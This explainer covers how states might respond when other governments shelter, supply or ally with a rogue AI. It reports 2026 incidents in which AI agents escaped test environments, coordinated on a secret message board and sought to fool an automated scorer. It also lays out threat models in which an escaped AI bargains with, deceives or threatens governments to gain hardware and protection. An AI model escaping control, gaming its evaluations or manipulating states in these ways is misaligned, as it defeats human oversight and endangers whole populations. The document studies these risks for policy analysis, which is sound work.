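# How states respond to a rogue AI that other states are helping: military matching, escalation and treaty bans on assistance

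## What a rogue AI is and why state help matters

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts on its own, outside the control of any person or institution. Writers on AI safety mostly imagine such a system facing every government at once, in which case they would share an interest in switching it off. The problem is harder when some governments shelter the system, supply it or fight on its side. The other governments would need to find out who is responsible, decide whether to build up their own military AI and whether to attack the machines the system runs on, keep the confrontation from becoming a war, and try to agree on a ban on helping the system. There is no public evidence that any government has faced this situation. Few authors have written about it directly, so most conclusions have to be inferred from work on unaided rogue AI, arms races, deterrence and arms control.

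### Who is in control

An AI system is rogue when nobody can order it to stop and expect it to comply. A system that an army or intelligence service directs is not rogue, however much damage it does, because its operators can call it off and their government is responsible for it. A system that criminals use to break into banks or run scams is not rogue either, because the criminals control it.

An AI system becomes rogue when the people responsible for it lose control and can no longer direct or stop it. This could happen to a company's product, a criminal's tool or a military's weapon.

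News reports use "rogue" for almost any AI that does something its makers did not intend. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, distinguishes an AI that merely misbehaves from a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The stricter sense is the one that matters for relations between states, because other governments can take their complaints to the developer if it can still switch the system off.

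State help makes it harder to distinguish a rogue AI from a state weapon. If a government shelters an AI that it could shut down at will, it has a weapon, and other states can treat it like any other foreign weapon. If the government cannot shut the AI down, it is helping something it does not control. Outsiders would have trouble telling which was the case, and the government itself might overestimate its control.

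### What a rogue AI needs in order to last

To survive for months or years, a rogue AI would need compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI systems), electricity, money, people to do physical work and deal with institutions, and protection for the buildings that house its hardware. The comparison below is an inference from how data centres, banks and police forces work.

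| Need | Through theft or fraud | From a government |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Hijacked servers, or servers rented under a false name, until the owner notices | Data centres whose operators have orders to keep them running |
| Electricity | Whatever the hijacked servers draw; a large unexplained load attracts attention | A grid connection, and priority in a shortage |
| Money | Stolen funds and earnings under false identities, which banks can freeze | A budget, bank accounts and a lawful way to spend |
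| People | Hirelings and dupes, who may quit or talk | Technicians, officials and soldiers under orders |
| Physical protection | Secrecy | Police, air defences and a border |

Money is probably the easiest of these to get without a state, and it buys some help from people. Physical protection is the hardest to get without one. A criminal can hide a server but cannot defend a building for long against a police raid, let alone an air strike. Large-scale compute and the power to run it are the next hardest. A big data centre stays in one place, draws a load that the local utility can measure, and needs a steady supply of replacement parts. It is hard to keep one secret from the government of the country it is in, and very hard to keep it running against that government's wishes.

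How much state help matters depends on how much compute a rogue AI would need, which nobody knows. A system that stayed small might copy itself across thousands of stolen machines without any government's help. It could still do harm, since an attack can cost very little. In British tests in November 2026, one AI model broke into a well-defended simulated network using an estimated $50 of computing. If a system tried to grow, train more capable successors or survive a determined search, a state's help could decide whether it lasted.

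If a state protects the data centre where a rogue AI runs, other governments have to coerce or attack that state to shut the AI down. Without state help, the shutdown is a job for police, cloud companies and network operators, who may have to work across several countries but don't face an army.

### Levels of aid

An aiding state is a government that knowingly aids a rogue AI at one of three levels: tolerating it, supplying it or allying with it. The government may act out of fear, ambition or a belief that it can manage the system.

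Tolerance, the lowest level of state help, means that the government knows a rogue AI is running within its reach and could shut it down, but does not. It need not give the system anything. Supply means active help short of fighting: compute, money, or legal cover such as a front company, an official licence or a refusal to let foreign investigators in. Alliance means that the government's forces and the rogue AI fight together, in attack or defence. A government can move up these levels in small steps, and the first step up from tolerance may look like ordinary business, such as a state-owned utility continuing to sell power to a data centre after a warning.

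A host state is any state on whose territory a rogue AI's computers run, whether or not its government knows. A host that does not know is not aiding the AI, and its government may be the most eager to help stop the AI once told. An aiding state does not have to be a host, since it could pay for servers in a third country that is unaware of their use.

The difference between an unwitting host and a tolerating one is whether the government knows about the AI, but officials don't all learn things at the same time. A technician may see the evidence weeks before a minister does, and some officials may prefer not to ask. Anyone accusing a state of tolerance therefore has to show that people with the authority to act had the information and the means, and still failed to act as time passed.

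### How close reality has come

In 2026 several AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, broke into systems their makers did not intend them to access. The best documented case began in July, when the American company OpenAI tested the hacking skill of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosed damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* lists several credentials and a small set of internal datasets, and Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models.

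The scale became clear only in August, when researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their findings after six days on OpenAI's premises. Agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The researchers also corrected the first explanation, that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly seeking the test's answers. Most were looking for ways to fool its automated scorer. Axios concluded that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

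The White House was monitoring the incident by 23 July, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026). Congress had related bills before it by then or soon after. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly, including in a "loss of control scenario". Astral Codex Ten, which describes the bill, thought it was too soon to attribute lawmakers' interest to the breach. In September, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would set security standards for AI agents. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI", at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted developers to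 pay for damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. In December, House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing law, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

The Australian case involved a foreign government's system. On 19 June an OpenAI agent with a harmless assignment to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of its test and training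 runs. On 10 September it told the Australian agency concerned by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or retained access.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman that the company had taken too long and promised "legal consequences", according to BBC reporting cited in Siew's *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle* (2026). He also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, and three other government systems may have been affected, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). In November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. These include considering compulsory, time-limited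 reporting of AI safety incidents, and the government is also weighing a new failure-to-prevent offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). A dedicated regulator is to follow, with what Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) calls "significant penalties".

Australia thus treated the breach as a company's fault, which was easier because the company came forward and was from an allied country. The news broke during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), the commentator Cory Alpert argued that the breach raised the first real prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision. If the same agent had entered a Chinese ministry's server, Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe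 an American company's claim that it was an accident. Canberra took nine days to pass the warning upwards, even though it was friendly and had no reason to hide anything, so a few days of inaction by a host state are very little evidence that it is tolerating a rogue AI.

The most recent evidence of ability comes from a deliberate test. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, it had no weak path for the models to find. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median cost of $168, a median time of 15.4 hours and a fastest time of just over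 five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July breach, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

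None of these systems was a rogue AI in the strict sense. The agents in the two breaches were working on tasks OpenAI had set, and the British test took place in a simulation on its testers' instructions. Experts disagreed about whether the word fit even in a looser sense. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent in the July breach had done what it was asked and cheated along the way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, though he did not claim that the model had malicious goals. No published account describes any of these systems as setting itself up as a lasting independent actor, and none mentions help from a government. The incidents are good evidence that current models can break into real systems uninvited, but much weaker evidence about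 whether a model could keep itself running for a year while people hunted for it.

### The security dilemma and deterrence

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less safe. The others arm in turn, and all of them can end up worse off though none wanted a war. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is at its worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Much military AI is hard to tell apart in this way, since software that finds the holes in a state's own network will also find them in a neighbour's. A state that armed itself against a rogue AI on foreign soil would face this dilemma. Its new drones and cyber units would work just as well against the host state's army, so the host would have to plan for that and might rely more on the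 rogue AI for its own defence.

Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. It works only if the threatened party has something to lose, believes the threat, and expects to be identified as the culprit. A rogue AI is hard to deter this way because it has no cities or citizens, it may keep copies in several places, and nobody can be sure what it would count as a loss. A state that helps it has territory, trade and leaders who want to stay in power. State help therefore protects the AI but also gives other governments a target they know how to threaten. Such threats are likely to work best against a state that merely tolerates the AI and has little invested in it. A military ally that depends on the AI for its defence may fear losing it more than it fears sanctions.

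Deterrence by denial means preventing an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Against a rogue AI, this would include hardening networks, checking who rents large amounts of compute and guarding the supply of advanced chips. These measures have an advantage over punishment because they do not require knowing what the AI values. But a state aiding the AI can undo much of their effect by supplying what other governments have restricted. The Zero Energy results are discouraging for network defences because the simulated company followed many of the practices that security experts recommend, and the two newest models still compromised it every time. The test did not measure whether alert defenders would have stopped them.

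## Why a government might help a rogue AI

A government that helps a rogue AI risks sanctions or war for something it does not control. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that some governments might help anyway if the AI offered them enough. Others reply that no government that understood the danger would help, since its own people would die along with everyone else. Both sides assume that states want to survive, but they disagree about what a government would believe when the AI made its offer.

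### The bargain

Shulman considers an AI that has taken over the servers it runs on and can copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to other machines. It still needs hardware and people to build more hardware. It can offer its own ability in exchange, which Shulman thinks might be "worth as much as the planet".

Under the deal he describes, a state would provide physical infrastructure and workers to build robots or server farms, and the AI would control what they built. In return, the state would get technology that let it catch up with the leading powers. His first example of a state that might be tempted is North Korea, but he also names China and Russia, assuming that the United States and its allies are ahead.

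A rogue AI's offer is tempting because governments are racing each other. Shulman told Patel that a major power left out of AI-driven industrial growth would be helpless against one that had gone through it. The more a lagging state fears this, the more it will concede to avoid it, so a rogue AI would have much less to offer if the leading powers shared their technology or agreed to slow down. The offer is also only as valuable as the rogue AI's advantage over the best model the government can get lawfully.

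Neither party has much reason to trust the other, and an AI that had built its own industry might no longer need to keep its promises. Shulman answers that the AI could immediately hand over some things whose value the government could check, such as a working weapon design or a list of flaws in a rival's software. This would prove that the AI could deliver, but it would give the government very little evidence of what the AI would do five years later, when it no longer depended on the government's power stations.

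The AI could also point out that a government that refuses risks falling further behind the leading powers and seeing another country or organisation take the deal instead. It could approach several governments in secret and tell each that its neighbour was close to agreeing. A government could not easily check this without revealing that it was in talks too. Once one state did accept, its rivals would have a stronger reason to follow than any argument the AI could make.

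Shulman adds that a rogue AI could threaten governments as well as offer them inducements. An AI that could make a pathogen capable of killing most people could bargain like a nuclear power. It could release a slow-acting disease and give the cure only to those who surrendered. It could also use hacked systems to locate individual leaders and threaten them. A government might receive offers well before it faced threats, because the threats require a working biological weapon or a way to harm a leader, while an offer requires only something useful to provide.

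A state that accepted might soon become hard to attack. Shulman recalled that American forces in the Iraq wars inflicted roughly 100 times as many losses as they suffered, largely because their weapons were better aimed. He expects AI to improve an ally's sensors and targeting quickly, before any new factories are ready, so the AI would need fewer allies than one might think. If he is right, other governments would have only a short time before the arrangement became hard to stop.

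Shulman's historical model is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. The Spaniards were few, and local peoples who resented Aztec rule made up the overwhelming majority of the force that brought the empire down. Spain later subjugated those allies too. Each ally can therefore have a sensible reason to join, and all of them can still lose. Because Shulman chose the case for the way it ended, it isn't evidence of how often such alliances form. A government hosting a rogue AI would also have an advantage that Spain's allies lacked, since an AI in a data centre depends on its host for electricity. Shulman told Patel that a rogue AI would be most vulnerable in its earliest phase, when its chips are few and easy to identify. The host would have real power over the AI at the start but would lose it gradually, perhaps without ever reaching a point when ending its help seemed urgent.

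Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse. "One might hope that," Shulman answered, but he thought the AI could argue that it had never agreed to be governed by the officials in charge when it was made, and that it would give up little by treating its helpers well. He saw persuasion as one tool among several and did not think it would be enough alone, since people resist it. He also did not think an AI takeover was the most likely outcome. He put the chance of a forcible one at one in four or one in five, depending on the day.

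### Two scenarios

Two pieces of speculative fiction give different accounts of how states might end up serving a rogue AI. They illustrate how this could happen but are not evidence that it would, because the governments' decisions in them are invented.

Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* is a variation on *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to build superhuman AI. Rogue AIs begin to spread in mid-2026, after a developer releases a capable model openly, and about 100,000 copies are running by November. Of these, 70% exist to earn money and 20% are cyberwarfare agents that began with state resources. Governments like the cyberwarfare agents because they can hide which country they came from, take risks that human operators would avoid and cover part of their own costs. In reality, November 2026 has passed with no public sign of anything similar.

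In Ånestrand's scenario, China steals an advanced American model called Agent-2 early in 2027. Both countries then send out more autonomous agents, and the cyberwarfare share rises to 25% of a rogue population that reaches about a million. By these figures, the number of rogue AIs with a military origin grows from roughly 20,000 to 250,000 within months. Outsiders persuade a few copies of Agent-2 to hand over their weights, and a cloud company that notices other copies on its servers sells access to them instead of telling the authorities. The two governments launch weapons that they can't call back, and keep launching more because the weapons remain useful, without ever considering an offer from a rogue AI.

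Many other governments in the story make it a crime to pay a rogue AI or help it in any way, while some openly welcome the extra labour. The governments that welcome it want cheap work and have no plan to overturn the world order, so they may not see themselves as doing anything dangerous. The United States and China cooperate closely only after a much more capable AI escapes in October 2027. In Ånestrand's story, then, governments use or tolerate rogue AIs while the AIs are weak, and unite against them once one is strong enough to threaten everybody. The story ends with the strongest rogue AI negotiating a settlement that gives it territory in space.

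Joshua Clymer's *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* is much bleaker. An AI called U3 secretly escapes from the company that built it and sets the United States and China against each other. It hopes for a full nuclear war, which does not happen, and then releases engineered diseases in 30 major cities. U3 has already vaccinated criminal groups and cults that it can manipulate, and they help it rebuild industry faster than the other survivors can. It then offers those survivors vaccines and disease-resistant crops if they surrender. U3 benefits from the conflict between the two governments, but none of its willing helpers are states.

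U3 would gain little by revealing itself to a state sponsor, because its maker does not know about the escape and is still improving the copies it runs. Shulman also expects a takeover to begin in secret if it can. If so, an AI that openly approaches a government has probably already been discovered or is running short of computers. The government would then have more bargaining power than the AI implied, but it would also be dealing with an AI that other states were already hunting.

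### The argument that no state wants to die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that a well-informed government would not be tempted. They make this argument in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, which is about states that might defy a treaty by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They say that nobody knows how to make such a system do what its operators want, so whoever built it would die along with everyone else. In their view, states take risks but don't seek their own destruction. They point out that North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them on its enemies, because its leaders know they would not survive the war.

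Applying the argument to states that help a rogue AI is a small inference. If building an uncontrolled superintelligence is suicidal, giving one a data centre is too. Helping may be even harder to justify than building, because a state that knows the AI has already escaped can't hope, as a builder can, that it will turn out obedient.

Other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, reach a similar conclusion about treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban led by the United States and China. They expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better, and propose benefits for joining and, if necessary, economic sanctions for staying out. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.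 Both arguments come from the same circle, so the second is not independent support for the first.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some state might be reckless enough to pursue superintelligence if its government believed this had a 95% chance of bringing it great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think those odds are badly wrong, and their argument rests on death being nearly certain. But Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, which is far closer to 5% than to near-certainty. That figure covers AI development in general, and the danger from a system that has already escaped control should be higher. Even so, a minister who wanted to help such a system could still find respectable experts whose estimates were low enough to make the risk seem acceptable.

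The argument also covers only an AI that could kill everyone. A rogue AI that breaks into banks, or writes software for whoever shelters it, does not threaten its host with extinction. A government could understand such an AI and still decide that the money was worth the trouble. It would not be knowingly choosing its own destruction, though it might be wrong about what the AI would become.

### A worked choice

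A small calculation shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. The numbers are invented and estimate nothing.

Suppose a state gains 10 from helping if the AI keeps its word and loses 100 if the AI does not. If *p* is the probability that the AI keeps its word, the expected gain from helping is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*), or 110*p* − 100. A secure state loses nothing by refusing, so it helps only if the expected gain is above zero, which requires *p* to exceed 100/110, or about 91%.

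A state might instead expect to lose 50 by refusing, perhaps because a stronger neighbour is about to overrun it. That state will help the AI if 110*p* − 100 is greater than −50, which requires *p* to exceed only 50/110, or about 45%. It would accept the same offer, with nothing extra from the AI, even if it thought betrayal slightly more likely than not.

A state's decision also depends on what other states do. Suppose a state would lose 50 by refusing, but only if a rival accepted, and it thinks there is a 50% chance of that. Its expected loss from refusing is then 25, and the threshold is about 68%. One acceptance, or even a rumour of one, therefore puts pressure on every other state.

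Yudkowsky and Soares would object that 100 is far too small a number for the death of everyone, so the right-hand column below uses 10,000.

| Expected loss from refusing | Lowest *p* at which the state helps, if betrayal costs 100 | Lowest *p* at which the state helps, if betrayal costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 25 | 68% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 45% | 99.4% |

With the larger number, even the state facing invasion has to be almost certain of the AI's good faith before helping it. If the loss from betrayal is only 100, a secure state that believed the 95% odds would help, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. So the argument that no state would help because none wants to die depends on governments believing that betrayal would mean total destruction, and on their having something left to lose if they refuse. A dictator who expects a victorious rival to hang him may not consider the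 end of the world much worse.

The calculation also assumes that a state escapes the harm by refusing. If another state is going to help the AI regardless, and the AI then kills everyone, the state that refused suffers the same harm and has also given up its chance of the 10. Fear of extinction then gives a state reason to stop the other state, by force or by threatening penalties that change its choice, but little reason to refuse to help the AI itself.

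People who take the danger seriously have already reasoned this way. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. They add that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. The parallel with a government helping a rogue AI is loose, because all three men run companies that build advanced AI and they hope to control what they build. Still, their example suggests that understanding a danger is not enough to keep people away from it.

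### Why a government might misjudge the danger

A government would have to judge the danger from contested evidence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. The 2026 breaches did not resolve the disagreement, and experts could not even agree on whether to call those agents rogue. When scientists are divided, officials can choose whom to believe. Shulman told Patel that someone in national security who cared only about outpacing foreign rivals might promote the scientists who saw little to worry about. A cabinet that badly wanted a rogue AI's help would have the same motive to favor those scientists.

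Governments have also gone ahead when their own scientists took a risk of extinction seriously enough to study it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a leading Manhattan Project scientist calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer thought the calculation was probably wrong but remained deeply concerned, and the team debated it until the day of the detonation. The United States was at war and had feared that Germany would get the bomb first. A weak state with a hostile neighbour and an offer from an AI would feel similar pressure, and it would probably have fewer experts to assess the risk.

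Better evidence could make ignorance less likely. Shulman hopes for experiments that catch an AI planning to seize control, because they would frighten each government and show it that the others had reason to be frightened too. He warned Patel that their effect could fade, because people round the risk down to zero and go ahead once it seems to have fallen to 1% or 0.1%.

Even a well-informed government consists of people whose interests differ from the country's. A president facing a coup next month may care little about a betrayal ten years away. In the invented numbers, suppose betrayal would do 100 units of harm to the country, but the leader would feel only 40 because most of it would fall on successors. If the leader expects to lose 50 personally by refusing, helping is the better choice for the leader even if the AI is certain to break its word. An AI that could threaten or enrich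 a few people would not need to persuade a whole state, and Shulman stresses how much it might know about them from hacked systems.

The same attachment to power could work against the AI. Rulers who tolerate no independent centre of power at home, as in North Korea, have strong reason to distrust an AI they can't control. Shulman names North Korea as a possible partner for the AI, so its rulers' distrust may be one of the better protections available. That protection would fail if they believed they could shut off the AI's electricity whenever they liked.

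A government might also help without knowing it. Patel, who had argued that no state would be stupid enough to make the bargain, suggested that the AI could pose as a Japanese crime syndicate that wanted a server farm because Amazon would not rent it one. Even officials who fully understood the dangers of AI could help one if they failed to recognise it. An AI could also admit what it was but lie about its aims. Patel cited the example of Lyndon Johnson. Southern conservatives, experienced politicians who had known Johnson for years, promoted him for decades as their ally before he became, in Patel's view, the biggest force for American liberalism since Franklin Roosevelt.

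A state fooled in this way becomes an aiding state only if it learns the truth and keeps helping the AI. By then, the AI may be running part of the state's hospitals or air defences. Cutting it off would be far more damaging to the state than turning it away at the start would have been, and other governments might already have traced an attack to the state's territory.

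## Finding out who is behind an attack and who is helping

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and who was behind it. Tracing an attack to servers in a particular country shows where some of the computers are, but not who gave the orders or whether anybody did. If a rogue AI may be involved, investigators also have to work out whether that country's government is the attacker, a helper or another victim. An American exercise in 2025 suggests that much would depend on the answer.

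### The Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and had a new group of players, with 50 players in total. They played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

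In the first turn, a massive cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible, but the players must advise the president how to respond.

In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have since spread through digital systems around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

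In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war that called for an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they might want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. The players saw confrontation and cooperation as mutually exclusive, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close help.

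The players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards disruptive preventive measures. Attribution takes time, and a government that fears another attack may feel it can't wait, so it could confront China and learn a week later that it needed China's help.

The exercise is better evidence of how policy specialists reason than of what a real cabinet would do. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and one run had just one among its 12 players. RAND made small changes to the scenario between runs and drew its findings from observers' notes. Nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise cannot show whether Beijing would have accepted an American offer to cooperate. The scenario is one of nine in a series that RAND had run 52 times in about a year, according to Rich Girven, who worked on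 it.

### The case the players did not face

In RAND's game, the players first suspected various culprits and then faced AI agents that had no sponsor. The game did not test a rogue AI with state help, so the points below about that case are inferences.

A government facing an aided rogue AI would have to confront the aiding state to make it stop and cooperate with other states to keep the AI from spreading, two responses that the players thought incompatible. If the aiding state were small and isolated, the two might work together fairly well, since Washington and Beijing could pressure it jointly. If China were the aiding state, the United States would have to confront the same government whose help it needed to secure a large share of the world's networks. Beijing would have the same problem if the United States were aiding the AI.

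The two governments might still cooperate in some ways during a confrontation. Their technical staff could exchange the addresses of infected servers while their leaders argued about sanctions. RAND's players wanted a somewhat similar mix of a back channel to China and ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. But deterring a rival from starting something new is easier than making it give up an AI it relies on.

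Investigators who mistook an aiding state for an innocent host might show its officials what they knew about the AI, and the officials could pass it on to the AI. Investigators who made the opposite mistake might threaten the one government that could switch the servers off quickly.

Officials in Europe have faced a milder version of this choice in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. They had to decide whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Wider sharing helps unwitting hosts find the problem but also warns any state that is protecting the attacker.

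### What to do before the answer is known

RAND's players looked for measures that would be right whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" options. They wanted to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military assets such as command and communications systems. They also wanted to isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and to plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and self-driving vehicles.

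A government can take all of these steps at home without accusing anyone, so they would also suit a response to a rogue AI that another state is helping. They would reduce the damage from a second attack, which should make it easier to wait for better evidence. But they would not be enough to stop the AI, because the government could not isolate data centres that the aiding state is guarding.

The players doubted that the United States could carry out even the domestic measures well. They did not know which machines were most at risk or whether anyone could shut them down selectively, and they worried about the wider effects on society. A shutdown would need the help of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them foreign. In two runs, some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment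 needed for the recovery.

The players identified several other capabilities that the United States lacked or needed to improve:

- rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack
- secure communications, since a rogue AI might have compromised ordinary networks
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
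- ways to strike back at a rogue AI, from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons
- a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis

Since the exercise, *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) has proposed an American "AI threat fusion center", which could supply some of the missing analysis. The US government would still depend on companies for much of the evidence. RAND's players noted that the government has limited ability to monitor an AI's behaviour and would need information from the owners of the affected networks. The European players similarly had to rely on a developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

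The back channel could be especially useful if a state might be helping the AI. One government could privately tell another which servers were involved and ask it to act. An innocent host could then fix the problem without public embarrassment, and an aiding state could no longer claim ignorance. But if the two governments had never discussed rogue AI before, the host might take the message for a trick or a pretext for attack.

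The European scenario involved criminals using an AI model, so it offers only indirect evidence about rogue AI. The model, FlowGPT, was fictional, and its developer had public money and government backing. In the second turn, a rival developer let anyone download an equally capable model with few safeguards. Shamir and colleagues found that players without agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. International negotiations also moved too slowly to help.

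The players were reluctant to act against FlowGPT's developer because that meant admitting their own government had failed. A host state might hesitate for the same reason if a company it had championed lost control of a model. Other states could easily mistake this hesitation for deliberate protection of the AI.

An earlier American exercise came closer to combining a rogue AI with state involvement. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then added signs of foreign interference. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) reports that one participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events.

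*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a later paper from the institute, suggests setting thresholds with a warning scale that runs from level 0, normal operation, to level 5, where control has fundamentally failed and corrective measures do not work. Its warning signs include an AI acquiring resources without permission. The scale could help governments agree on how serious a loss of control was, but they would still have to find out whether a state was helping the AI.

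### What investigators can learn

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how hard attribution can be even when nobody is trying to hide. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model had powered the attack, although it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

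OpenAI had not known either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found in an internal investigation. OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them.

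A government could make the same mistake. Its foreign minister might sincerely deny an attack that an AI from one of its own laboratories was carrying out. Other governments should therefore treat a denial as weak evidence, even if they think it is sincere. They also could not expect a state that was helping the AI to come forward as OpenAI did.

The hardware could at least have led investigators to OpenAI. The agents' weights stayed on the company's own computers, and the agents made no attempt to copy themselves or find replacement machines, as Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* points out. A rogue AI trying to survive would have good reason to do both. Investigators might then trace it to a cloud company or a hacked university that knew nothing about it.

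*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that victims can see what an AI agent does to them but have no direct way to connect it to its operator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public data might reveal a loss of control, warns that linking suspicious patterns to a particular rogue AI is harder than spotting them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that powerful AI will make confident attribution impossible.

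That prediction may prove right, but investigators were still making some progress in late 2026. In November, Google linked what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave forensic traces that are easy to notice. But the hackers' language does not establish whether a government sent them.

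Investigators also cannot tell much about who controls an AI from how much of the work it does. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and thought the Chinese state had probably sponsored. AI agents carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical operations, against about 30 targets. By contrast, no human directed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has since disclosed that its own models broke into three other organisations during testing (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Investigators now have to consider from the start that nobody may have ordered an attack.

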